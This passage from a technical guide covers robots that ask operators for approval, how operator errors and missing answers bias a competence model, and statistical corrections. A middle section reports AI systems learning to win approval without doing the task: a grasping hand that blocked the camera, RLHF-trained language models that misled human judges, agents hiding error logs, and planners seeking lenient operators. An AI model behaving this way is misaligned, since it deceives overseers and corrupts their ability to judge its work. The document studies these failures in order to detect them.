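The method compares each answer with the robot's belief about its position, so it doesn't need an oracle, meaning a person who always answers and is always right. This works if the robot's sensors keep that belief roughly correct. A competence model that checked answers against its outcome model in the same way would inherit the outcome model's mistakes. For example, if the outcome model predicted that every door would open, an operator who approved everything would get a high accuracy score, while a careful operator would look unreliable.

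Uncertainty about the robot's position also distorts the availability estimates. If one helper always answers and another never does, a robot that is uncertain whose office it is outside will attribute some unanswered questions to the wrong person. A system that calls a named remote operator avoids this problem because there is no doubt about who was asked.

A helper's accuracy also depends on what the robot's question includes. The same group ran two user studies, one with a toy robot asking about building blocks and one with a real mobile robot asking where it was. A person secretly controlled each robot. The researchers varied whether the question included the surroundings, the robot's best guess, how uncertain that guess was, and information about the sensor evidence behind the guess. The same combination produced the most accurate answers in both studies, and it was not the one a panel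 of specialists had expected to work best. So an engineer should test the wording of an approval request on the people who will answer it. The test should include cases where the robot's guess is wrong, because an operator who defers to the robot would look accurate whenever the guess is right.

### Answers that are missing for a reason

Rosenthal and colleagues give each helper a fixed availability that doesn't depend on what the answer would have been. With approvals, availability and the answer are often related. Requests with hard-to-interpret camera pictures take longer to answer, so they are the ones that time out. Heavy fire doors tend to be in concrete stairwells, where the radio signal is poor, so requests about them may get no answer. An operator who would rather not refuse a colleague's parcel may leave the request unanswered.

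If answers are missing because of something the robot records, such as the type of door, the engineer can avoid the distortion by comparing answers within each type. If the cause is something the robot doesn't record, such as the state of the latch, the remaining answers are a biased sample, and the engineer can't detect the bias from those answers.

Suppose the careful operator at door B answers in time for 95% of the attempts that would succeed but only 60% of those that would fail. That leaves 19% of requests unanswered. The table compares this with a faulty connection that loses 19% of requests at random. If every request were answered, the approval rate would be 62.8% in both cases.

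| How the model stores a timeout | Approval rate, random loss | Approval rate, hard requests time out |
|---|---|---|
| As a refusal | 50.9% | 58.3% |
| As an approval | 69.9% | 77.3% |
| As missing | 62.8% | 71.9% |

Storing timeouts as missing gives the right approval rate only when they occur at random. Storing them as refusals comes closest when hard requests time out, because most of those attempts would have failed, but it makes the robot look much too weak when a bad connection causes the timeouts. If timeouts are stored as missing, an engineer can later calculate the rate with all of them counted as refusals and again with all of them counted as approvals, which nobody can do once the model has stored them as one or the other. The rate with complete answers must lie between these two, so a range of 58% to 77% shows how much the missing answers could change the result.

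The designer must separately choose what the robot does at a timeout. Under verified autonomy, it has to wait or hand the door over. The competence-aware system has no signal for an unanswered request, so an engineer building such a system has to add one. Letting the robot proceed can save time, and with the earlier costs, proceeding after a random loss has an expected cost of 9, slightly less than the 10 for manual operation. But when hard requests time out, 84% of the unanswered attempts would fail, and the expected cost of proceeding rises to 17.8. Unless someone has shown that the silence is random, the robot should act as if the request was refused, and the model should store the answer as missing.

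A robot can also look for somebody else. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso consider robots that need a person in a particular place, for example to press a lift button. If nobody is there, the robot can wait, or it can go to an occupied office and bring someone back. The better choice depends on the likely wait, how long the search would take and how much it would disrupt somebody's work. Asking the same person again is less useful because, as Rosenthal and colleagues point out, a person's second answer is not independent of the first, unlike a second reading from a noisy sensor.

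### Choosing the moment to ask

A robot can also ask too early. If it requests approval for door B from the far end of the corridor, the operator can't see the latch yet and has to decide from general experience. The expected cost is 11 if the operator approves every such request and 12 if the operator refuses every one, compared with 9 if the robot acts without asking. When the careful operator can see the latch, the expected cost of asking is 7.15, so waiting at the door for a clear picture is worthwhile if the delay adds less than 1.85. Early answers also do lasting damage to the competence model, which would store them as if the operator had seen the evidence.

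*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) sets out rules for when CoBot, a robot that guides visitors around a building, should ask for help. CoBot has no arms, so it always needs help with doors. Before each movement, it also checks whether its position estimates are too widely spread and whether its likely positions call for different movements. The rule for asking can use one of these conditions alone, require both, or accept either.

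A rule that has the robot ask only when its candidate movements conflict is attractive if questions interrupt people, because it limits questions to cases where the answer could change what the robot does next. It also biases the record, because the operator's answers then come only from situations where the robot was uncertain.

Badly timed questions can affect later answers too. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues warn that a robot that asks too often or at the wrong times may annoy people, while one that asks too rarely may fail at its task. They used data from an online user study to model how helpful people are in an office, with separate terms for the person and the context. The 2011 availability model penalizes the robot for answered questions but not for unanswered ones, because it assumes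 that someone who doesn't answer wasn't bothered. The robot can therefore keep asking people who rarely respond without penalty. But a question can interrupt someone even if they ignore it, and a person who is tired of interruptions may answer less often or approve just to end them. The model should therefore penalize every question the robot asks, whether or not anyone answers.

### Crediting late answers to the right action

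A late answer can be credited to the wrong action. Suppose the robot asks about door A, gives up waiting and drives on to door B before the operator's "yes" arrives. If the model credits the answer to whatever the robot is doing at the time, it records the operator's approval of door A as approval of door B. Numbering each request prevents this. Each request should also expire, because the latch may have moved since the operator's picture was taken two minutes ago.

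Overrides and other spontaneous feedback have no request number. Knox and Stone faced this problem in a game called Mountain Car, where a program controls a car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The program chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a trainer to judge each one. TAMER therefore spreads the credit for each key press over several recent actions. It starts from a probability density f for the trainer's delay, and the credit for an action that began u seconds ago and ended v seconds ago is

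credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = v to x = u

Each action's share of the credit for a key press is the probability that the trainer was responding to that action. Nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds, so shorter delays have zero probability. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a key press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

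Nineteen people trained the car this way, and on average their programs accumulated more reward over 20 attempts than two versions of a standard learning algorithm. Knox and Stone report no comparison with a version that lacked the delay model, so the result doesn't show how much that model contributed. If the operator is remote, the delay also has to include connection lag. Half a second of total lag would move the window to between 0.7 and 1.1 seconds, and a system that kept the original window would credit the wrong actions every time.

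Overrides are harder still because a person may need several seconds to notice a problem, understand it and take over. The operator in Tempe began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. A model that applied the override only to that instant would treat the preceding seconds, when the car failed to recognise the pedestrian, as driving the operator had accepted. *Robot Learning on the Job* relabels the moments before an intervention so that the robot doesn't learn from them as if the person had approved of them.

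The length of the relabelled period is a compromise. In Tempe, relabelling three seconds would have missed the first wrong classification, while six would have covered it. But if a robot had been working normally until just before the override, relabelling six seconds would mark good actions as bad. An engineer can set the period by replaying a sample of recordings and noting when the problem first became visible. Relabelling works backwards from an override, so it can't help with the 58% of failures at door B that get no response.

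People also react to what they expect to happen. An operator may take over on the approach to a junction because the car seems likely to mishandle the turn. Spreading the blame over earlier actions would then penalise good driving, because the operator objected only to the expected turn. The base version of the competence-aware system assumes that feedback concerns the current situation and action. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* extends it to feedback based on what the person infers the system will do soon. Attributing such an override correctly requires logging the robot's planned next actions as well as its recent ones.

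## Checking whether the system is learning to win approval

The robot uses its record of people's answers to decide what to do. If its planning or training rewards approval, it can collect more approvals without opening more doors, even when every answer is credited to the right action. This can happen in three ways.

The robot may misjudge where it is competent. At door B, for example, the rubber-stamper's approvals lead to more autonomy even though the robot pushes the door exactly as before. The robot may instead choose when and whom to ask so that its requests reach people who are likely to say yes. Or it may change how it acts so that failed attempts look successful.

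None of these requires intent. A planner that minimizes expected cost, or a training algorithm that repeats whatever scored well, can produce all of them. An engineer has to tell them apart because the remedies differ. Replacing a careless operator helps if the robot has misjudged its competence, but not if its planner then sends its requests to another careless operator.

### Choosing a lenient operator

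The planner in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* assumes that a refusal leaves the robot where it was. Under verified autonomy, the robot can therefore make progress only if a human approves its action. Whether that approval was correct affects the planner's calculation only through the outcome model.

With several operators, the planner also chooses whom to ask. Mahmud and colleagues write that their contextual model can plan to meet "the right operator in the right state". On their icy route, the right operator is the expert who can steer. At a door, though, the planner may favor the operator who approves most often.

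Suppose the robot at door B can send its request to either the careful operator or the rubber-stamper. With the door costs used earlier, asking has these expected costs:

| | Careful operator | Rubber-stamping operator | Cheaper to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated by a model that assumes success | 6.35 | 3.41 | rubber-stamper |
| True cost | 7.15 | 10.61 | careful operator |

If the outcome model predicts that every attempt will succeed, the planner counts each refusal as wasted manual work. It therefore picks the rubber-stamper for a predicted saving of 2.93 per request, but each request actually costs 3.46 more. The planner switches to the careful operator once the outcome model predicts about 46% of the failures that follow approvals.

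But an accurate overall failure rate isn't enough. If the robot doesn't record the latch, its calculated costs are the 11.37 and 11.05 found earlier, so it still slightly favours the rubber-stamper. To rank the operators correctly, it has to learn that attempts fail about 6% of the time after the careful operator approves them and 38% of the time after the rubber-stamper does.

The same calculation applies to timing. If a person checks work carefully in the morning but approves it without checking by late afternoon, a planner that assumes success would hold a parcel until then whenever the penalty for the delay was less than 2.93.

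All this is inferred from the models. Mahmud and colleagues did not test whether the planner would send more requests to lenient operators. In many deployments it couldn't, because a dispatcher or a rota decides who answers. Where the planner does choose, an engineer can assign some requests to operators at random and check whether the planner sends the rest disproportionately to people with high approval rates.

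### The hand that only appeared to grasp

The competence-aware system chooses among fixed actions, so it can't invent a new way of pushing a door. A robot has more freedom if an engineer also uses people's judgements to train its movements.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used method for training systems from human preferences. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. The algorithm uses these choices to fit a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and then trains the system by trial and error to score highly.

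OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. A delivery robot could do something similar by stopping where its body hides the gap between a door and its frame.

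### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The grasping robot is an anecdote without numbers, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the same kind of effect in language models. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that includes the 2017 work.

One of their models answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students. They judged the answers each model gave to 250 questions before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgements, and didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer.

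| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase.

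These percentages are false-approval rates, the q0 of the door example. Training raised q0 even though the evaluators' task and screen stayed the same, so a q0 measured before training would have been out of date afterwards.

The evaluators made a real effort to check the work. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The trained model's false arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

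As a control, Wen and colleagues ran the same training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The rewards during training were automated, however. The reading rewards came from models that imitated human judgements, and the programming reward was a pass on the two simplest tests, chosen to resemble the way evaluators checked programs. The models were also small by current standards. The experiment therefore shows that behaviour learned against a stand-in for people can work on real people, but the size of the effect may differ in other systems.

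### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

A remote operator sees a camera picture, not the whole corridor. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed mathematically what happens when feedback comes from someone with a partial view. Write G for the true value of a sequence of events, and G_obs for the value that the evaluator expects after seeing part of it. Ordinary training on the evaluator's preferences maximises the average of G_obs. The evaluator can be wrong in two directions:

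overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

If the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best in both average G_obs and average G, it must have a higher average G_obs and a lower average G, so its average G_obs − G is higher. That difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so overestimation (E⁺) must be higher, underestimation (E⁻) must be lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means lowering actual performance to make a good impression. Their theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same view.

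In one example, a software agent installs a program and can suppress its error messages. If the evaluator rarely suspects that an empty log hides a failure, training favours suppressing the errors. In a second example, the log is empty after a success and the evaluator suspects that the agent skipped the job, so training favours producing a long log, even though the evaluator would prefer not to read it. A delivery robot would inflate its performance if it learned to point the camera away from doors that stay shut. It would overjustify if it stopped to film every open door from three sides to convince a doubtful operator.

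Lang and colleagues then gave the training algorithm an exact description of what the evaluator saw and believed. In four small simulations with synthetic evaluators, this produced the best behaviour in three cases, while ordinary training produced it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck. In the failed case, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the feedback couldn't show which had happened. No engineer will have an exact description of a real operator's beliefs, but they proved that small errors in the description do limited harm when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity.

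### Robots trained against automated judges

Recent robot studies often replace the human evaluator with a vision-language model, which watches a video and scores how well the robot did. In *RoboReward* (2026), one such model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel, and two out of five to one that had opened a drawer correctly. Robots trained on such scores can learn to exploit these mistakes. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots trained against GPT-5 or Gemini-3-Pro appeared highly successful to the model without actually succeeding. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

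Those failures are easy to detect once someone measures success. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found one that is harder to detect. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a model called Robometer as the judge. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, and so did the share of failed attempts in which the arm opened the upper drawer, by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. The researchers then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each condition:

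| | Middle drawer opened | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

An engineer who tracked only success would have approved the policy trained on Robometer's scores. But training also increased wrong-drawer failures, even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes. In simulation, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, because most failures made little progress and scored low. Training favours outcomes that score higher than the ones they replace, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures replaced attempts that made little progress.

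An engineer can check before training whether the robot is likely to learn to win approval without doing the task. The engineer records some attempts by the untrained robot, labels each kind of failure, and has the judge score all the attempts. If any kind of failure scores above the attempts it competes with, training will probably make it more common. The prediction held in all nine of the researchers' studies, and they made seven of the predictions in advance. In a stacking task, the check flagged one of three arrangements of the blocks. Training raised the rate of wrong-block stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

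The same check should work with human judges, although Luo and colleagues didn't try it. A person would be less likely to confuse two drawers, so Robometer's particular mistakes don't carry over. But the reasoning about averages still applies, because it depends only on which failures score well. It also implies that the danger is greatest where the robot is weak, since a near miss scores further above the average when most attempts go badly.

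The language-model evidence transfers less completely to robots. A robot that sends a picture and the prompt "Open door?" can't fabricate statistics or write a misleading argument, though a robot that explains its requests in words might. A robot's failures are also easier to check, since a cheap sensor can show whether a door opened, while establishing the right answer about a long passage takes several careful readers. The rise in q0 is the result most likely to transfer, because training removes only the failures that evaluators catch.

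### When training on approval works

Training on approval can still be useful. Christiano and colleagues taught programs to play Atari games and simulated robots to move, with human feedback on less than 1% of the learners' interactions with their environment. OpenAI reports that about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The backflip was more elegant than one from a reward function that took the researchers two hours to write. Human feedback sometimes beat the standard reward because people rewarded useful intermediate steps.

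Results on physical robots are similar. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses people's preferences to guide a robot arm during training, then tests it with nobody intervening. The arm had much higher success rates at pushing a ball and moving a sandbag than it did with competing methods. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a new way of learning from human interventions raised average success on five tasks from 58.0% to 82.5% and reduced the share of interventions from 47.1% to 32.3%. Both methods in that comparison used human help, so it shows the value of using interventions well rather than the value of having them.

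Door B shows when to expect this kind of improvement. Suppose an operator now watches a recording of each attempt and judges whether it worked, with the same error rates as before. The engineer trains the robot to repeat only the attempts that the operator approved. If the robot can reproduce them (perhaps a firmer push frees the latch), its new success rate is

p_new = p·q1 / a

Success rises from 60% to 93.6% with the careful operator, but only to 62.3% with the rubber-stamper. Approval training therefore improves performance whenever q1 is larger than q0, but the improvement is large only when the operator can tell success from failure.

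But q0 is an average over different kinds of failure. Suppose that of every 100 attempts at door B, 36 fail visibly and the careful operator approves 2% of them. Another 4 fail in a way that looks like success, perhaps because the door swings open and closes again before the robot gets through, and the operator approves 82% of those. Together they give the careful operator's usual q0 of 0.10. One round of training changes the mix:

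| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 60% | 93.6% |
| Visible failures | 36% | 1.1% |
| Failures that look like success | 4% | 5.2% |
| Approval rate | 62.8% | 96.1% |
| False-approval rate q0 | 10% | 68% |

The training was worthwhile, since total failures fell from 40% to 6.4%. But the operator now approves two-thirds of the remaining failures, despite being as careful as before. Even this small increase in approved failures could matter if a deceptive failure did much more damage than a visible one, for example by trapping the robot in a doorway. Further rounds of training would also bring little benefit, because the operator can no longer identify most of the remaining failures.

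### Comparing approval with measured success

The basic test is to track the approval rate over time alongside a success rate measured without the operator's judgement. If approval rises and measured success doesn't, the system may be learning to win approval. The training score can't replace measured success. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model. The reward model's scores kept rising, but using them to choose a language model's outputs was no better than choosing at random. Asking people to confirm their earlier answers isn't a substitute either. In the same paper, people missed 91% of the cases in which the experimenter had secretly swapped their choice.

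A gap between the lines has several possible causes, and the details show which one is likely:

| Cause | Approval rate | Measured success | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | rises | rises | no kind of failure becomes more common |
| Misjudged competence | too high from the start | unchanged | the robot gains autonomy at doors where it still fails |
| Selection of lenient operators or moments | rises overall, but not for each operator and time of day | falls among approved attempts | requests shift towards lenient people or hours |
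| Behaviour that looks successful | rises for each operator | flat, or rises less than approval | operators approve new failures more often than old ones |
| Less careful operators | rises for each operator | unchanged | operators approve old failures more often too |

Suppose the robot at door B at first divides its requests equally between the two operators but eventually sends 90% to the rubber-stamper. The overall approval rate rises from 79% to 92%, although neither operator has changed. Success among approved attempts falls from 75% to 64%. The success rate across all attempts at door B stays at 60%, so an engineer who measured only that rate would miss the damage.

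To check whether the robot's behaviour or the operators' standards have changed, an engineer can mix recordings of old and new failures and ask operators to judge them without knowing which are which. If they approve more of the new failures than of the old ones, the robot's behaviour has become more convincing, and if they approve more of both than they used to, the operators have become more lenient.

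Showing that the success rate stayed flat also takes many attempts. With 200 attempts before training and 200 after, the 95% margin of error on the difference at door B is almost 10 percentage points, so a real improvement of several points could go unnoticed. With 1,000 attempts each time, the margin is about 4 points.

Approval can also rise for good reasons that a success rate doesn't capture. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators compared pairs of robot policies on the same task, and their preferences didn't match their own ratings of partial success in 11% of comparisons. Some preferred a robot that moved faster or succeeded on the first try, even when both robots had finished the job. An engineer who sees approval rise without the success rate should look at what the robot now does differently. A smoother push at door B is a real improvement, but it doesn't justify letting the robot open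 the door unsupervised.

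## Measuring and correcting for operator error

At door B, the rubber-stamping operator's approval rate is 35 percentage points higher than the robot's success rate. An engineer who knew the operator's two error rates, q1 and q0, could calculate the success rate from the approval rate. To measure the error rates, the engineer needs requests whose correct answers they already know.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

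All three quantities depend on what counts as success, so the definition has to come first. For the delivery robot, success might mean getting through the door within 30 seconds, without help and without touching anybody.

Suppose 10 of the 60 successes in every 100 attempts at door B need a second push. If the engineer counts these as failures, the success rate drops to 50%. The careful operator, who approves 98% of them, now seems to have a false-approval rate of 28% instead of 10%, even though the operator's answers are the same. The operators therefore need to know the definition of success too. Two people should also label the same recordings separately, because any disagreement between them would show up as operator error.

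### Building planted test cases

A planted test case is a request with a known correct answer, mixed in with the real ones. For door B, the test case could be a camera picture taken just before a past attempt, shown as if the robot were there now. The system records the operator's answer but sends no command to any robot. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command in a permission prompt was one such test.

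The hardest part is finding representative failures. Suppose that in nine out of ten failures at door B the latch has plainly caught, and the careful operator approves only 2% of them. In the tenth, the latch is in shadow, and the operator approves 82%. The overall q0 is the usual 0.10. If the engineer stages failures in good light, the measured q0 will be 0.02. If the engineer instead takes failures from the robot's log, all of them will be attempts that an operator approved, so most will have the latch in shadow, and the measured q0 will be about 0.68. To avoid both errors, the robot can attempt a random sample of requests regardless of the operator's answers, with someone at the door to step in. The pictures from those attempts become the test cases.

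Operators may also recognise planted cases, perhaps because the light in the picture doesn't match the time of day. If the rubber-stamper spots one planted failure in ten and refuses it, the measured q0 falls from 0.90 to 0.81, which raises the corrected success rate at door B from 60% to 80%. Planted failures that are too easy to spot bias the result in the same direction. Both problems make the operator look more careful and the robot more capable than they are, which is dangerous if the result will be used to grant autonomy.

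Planting many failures at once causes a similar problem, since people detect more targets when targets are common. If one request in 50 is a planted failure, collecting 100 planted failures takes 5,000 requests. Operators should know that tests exist, but not which requests are tests. Telling them their results may make them more careful, in which case the engineer has to measure the error rates again.

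### Correcting the approval rate

The approval-rate equation, a = p·q1 + (1 − p)·q0, can be rearranged as a = q0 + p·(q1 − q0). Solving for p gives

p = (a − q0) / (q1 − q0)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. An approval corresponds to a positive test, and an attempt that would succeed corresponds to a person who has the disease. At door B, the rubber-stamper's approvals give

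p = (0.954 − 0.90) / (0.99 − 0.90) = 0.60

The careful operator's approvals give (0.628 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10), which is also 0.60.

If q1 equals q0, the operator approves successes and failures at the same rate, so the denominator is zero and the approvals contain no information about success. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula still works when a test is worse than chance, so it could work even with approvals from an operator who approved failures more often than successes.

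The formula can also return impossible values. If the engineer used the q0 of 0.68 from the logged failures, the careful operator's approvals would give a success rate of about −17%. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticizes the estimator for often being negative. A clearly negative result is a useful warning to the engineer that the error rates aren't those of the operators who gave the approvals.

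An engineer without planted cases can try a range of plausible error rates, as Edwards and colleagues suggest. An approval rate of 95.4% rules out some of them, because it has to lie between q0, the share of failures that operators approve, and q1, the share of successes they approve. But if q1 is 0.99 and q0 is anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95, the robot's success rate could be as high as 81% or as low as 10%.

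### Separate error rates for each situation and operator state

The correction must use the error rates of the people who gave the answers. In the rota example, tired operators answer 90% of requests at door B and fresh operators answer 90% at door A. Suppose an engineer measures error rates on equal numbers of fresh and tired operators and gets an average q1 of 0.985 and q0 of 0.50. Applying these averages to both doors gives estimated success rates of 91% at door A and 87% at door B, when the true rates are 95% and 60%. Correcting the fresh and tired answers separately gives the true rate at each door.

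Measuring separate error rates for four kinds of door and two operator states takes 800 planted failures, at 100 for each combination. Sharing one set of error rates between doors would save most of this work, but it is risky when operators are careless. If the rubber-stamper's q0 is 0.94 at door B and the engineer uses the 0.90 measured at door A, the corrected success rate at door B is 78%, which is 18 points too high. For the careful operator, the same four-point mistake in q0 adds less than two points.

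Much of the recent work on this correction concerns language models that grade other models' output and make the same two kinds of error as an operator. Several of these papers write q0 for the chance of correctly rejecting a bad answer, which is 1 − q0 in the door example. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when one set of grader error rates is used to correct the scores of two models. On biology questions, one grader's q1 − q0 was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In one comparison, sharing the error rates led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. In a simulation where the grader's error rates differed enough between the models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

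Fiedler recommends measuring q1 − q0 for each model and checking that the difference is small, but this check can easily miss a problem. With 50 planted failures at each door, the standard error of the difference between two false-approval rates near 0.90 is six percentage points, so a four-point difference would probably go unnoticed.

A change in the success rate alone does not bias the Rogan–Gladen estimate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) varied the share of correct answers among the known cases from 25% to 75% while holding the graders' error rates fixed. The estimate stayed unbiased, unlike the alternatives they tested. An engineer can therefore test the operator on equal numbers of failures and successes, even for a door where failures are rare, provided the operator treats each kind of request the same way in the test as at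 work.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Suppose the engineer has 500 answers from door B and knows the error rates exactly. The standard error of the corrected success rate is

√(a·(1 − a) / 500) / (q1 − q0)

For the careful operator, this is 0.0216 / 0.88, or about 0.025. For the rubber-stamper, it is 0.0094 / 0.09, or about 0.10. The rubber-stamper's approval rate is the more precise of the two, but dividing by 0.09 multiplies its error by about 11.

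The error rates are also estimates. If the engineer measured q0 with 100 planted failures, its standard error is 0.03. Moving q0 one standard error from 0.90 changes the estimated success rate to 70% (at 0.87) or 40% (at 0.93). In about one in forty such sets of planted failures, the operator would approve at least 96 of the 100 by chance, and the estimated success rate would be negative.

The full variance has a term for each source of error. With n answers, m₀ planted failures and m₁ planted successes, it is

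[a·(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)²·q0·(1 − q0)/m₀ + p²·q1·(1 − q1)/m₁] / (q1 − q0)²

| Standard error of the success rate at door B | Careful operator | Rubber-stamping operator |
|---|---|---|
| 500 answers, error rates known | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 500 answers, 100 planted failures, 100 planted successes | 0.030 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited answers, same planted cases | 0.017 | 0.15 |
| No approvals, outcomes of 200 random attempts | 0.035 | 0.035 |

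The third row shows why years of approvals can't make up for having only a few planted cases. In a medical example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of pregnant women surveyed in East Africa tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and the correction reduced this to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 points, larger than the corrected estimate, mainly because the study that had measured the test's false positives included only 32 uninfected people.

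Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of about ten known successes and ten known failures, then adding more of whichever contributes more to the uncertainty. For the rubber-stamper, the best split is about two planted failures for each success. With 200 planted cases, this split reduces the standard error only from 0.18 to 0.175, so using a better operator matters more.

A simple plus-or-minus interval is misleading here, because errors of the same size in q0 move the estimate down by 20 points in one direction but up by only 10 in the other. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval from the 1978 paper performs poorly for this sort of reason. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval, which contained the true value close to 95% of the time in their simulations, while an interval calculated from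 the raw scores almost never did.

The engineer can also use the bootstrap, which involves resampling the answers and the planted cases thousands of times, repeating the correction each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Answers from one shift tend to resemble each other, so it is better to resample whole shifts than single answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole papers for the same reason, in correcting the errors of a language model that judged whether pairs of scientific review comments made the same point. The study measured the model's error rates on comparisons involving AI reviewers, and states that it assumed the same rates for comparisons between human reviewers. An engineer who applies day-shift error rates to the night shift should also state that assumption.

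### When to drop the approvals

The last row of the table is a problem for the whole procedure. Checking 200 random attempts at door B directly gives a standard error of 0.035. Using 200 known cases to calibrate the rubber-stamper and then adding 500 approvals gives a standard error of 0.18, which is no better than checking about seven attempts directly.

Lee and colleagues worked out when known cases are better used to calibrate a judge than to check attempts directly, assuming that the judge's answers are free and unlimited. If the judge's two error rates are equal, it has to be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven language models they tested on one benchmark was accurate enough, although a model was on an easier benchmark. By the same calculation, calibrating the careful operator at door B requires about a quarter as many known cases as checking attempts directly, whereas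 calibrating the rubber-stamper requires about 22 times as many.

The engineer can also combine direct checks with approvals. Fiedler describes a method called PPI++, which starts with the success rate in a randomly checked sample and adjusts it according to how unusual the sample looks:

estimated p = success rate in the sample + w·(approval rate overall − approval rate in the sample)

If 57% of the checked attempts at door B succeed, and the careful operator approves 60% of them but 62.8% of all requests, the sample was probably a little unlucky. With the best weight w, about 0.9, the estimate rises to 59.5%. Unlimited approvals from the careful operator would reduce the variance of a direct check by about 80%, compared with about 4% for the rubber-stamper.

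In Fiedler's simulations, this method was much more stable than Rogan–Gladen when judges were poor, because it can give bad judgements almost no weight. However, it needs checked attempts from the same door, and Lee and colleagues found that its basic version becomes biased if the success rate has changed since those attempts were checked. Rogan–Gladen is the better choice for an old log with no recorded outcomes, as long as the operators were careful and their error rates haven't changed.

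An engineer should drop the approvals from the competence model if the corrected interval is too wide to inform a decision. With the earlier costs, acting unsupervised at door B is cheaper than manual operation when the success rate is above 55%. The rubber-stamper's 95% interval runs from about 24% to 96%, so those approvals don't show which option is cheaper. The careful operator's interval runs from 54% to 66%, and with 1,000 answers instead of 500 it would lie entirely above 55%.

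A robot that stops treating approvals as evidence of its competence still needs the operator's permission to act, and it should still obey refusals. When the rubber-stamper does refuse a request at door B, the attempt would have had only a 13% chance of success.

### Comparing several operators on the same requests

If several people answer the same requests, their disagreements contain information about their error rates. Dawid and Skene published the standard model for this in 1979. It gives each person a separate q1 and q0 and treats the correct answer to each request as unknown.

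The calculation starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each operator's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each request would succeed, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A careful operator who disagrees with two careless ones can gradually gain more weight than both of them. With three operators, the data has seven independent frequencies, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns (one success rate and six error rates), but with two operators it has only three frequencies for five unknowns.

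The model needs no planted cases, but it assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose the robot fails at door B in 40 of every 100 attempts, and the camera can't show the latch in 30 of those failures. Three operators who see the same picture all approve the 60 successes and those 30 failures, and refuse the other 10. Because they always agree, the model estimates that all three are perfect and that the robot succeeds 90% of the time. The robot actually succeeds 60% of the time, and each operator's false-approval rate is 75%. Adding a fourth operator who sees the same picture would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong estimates.

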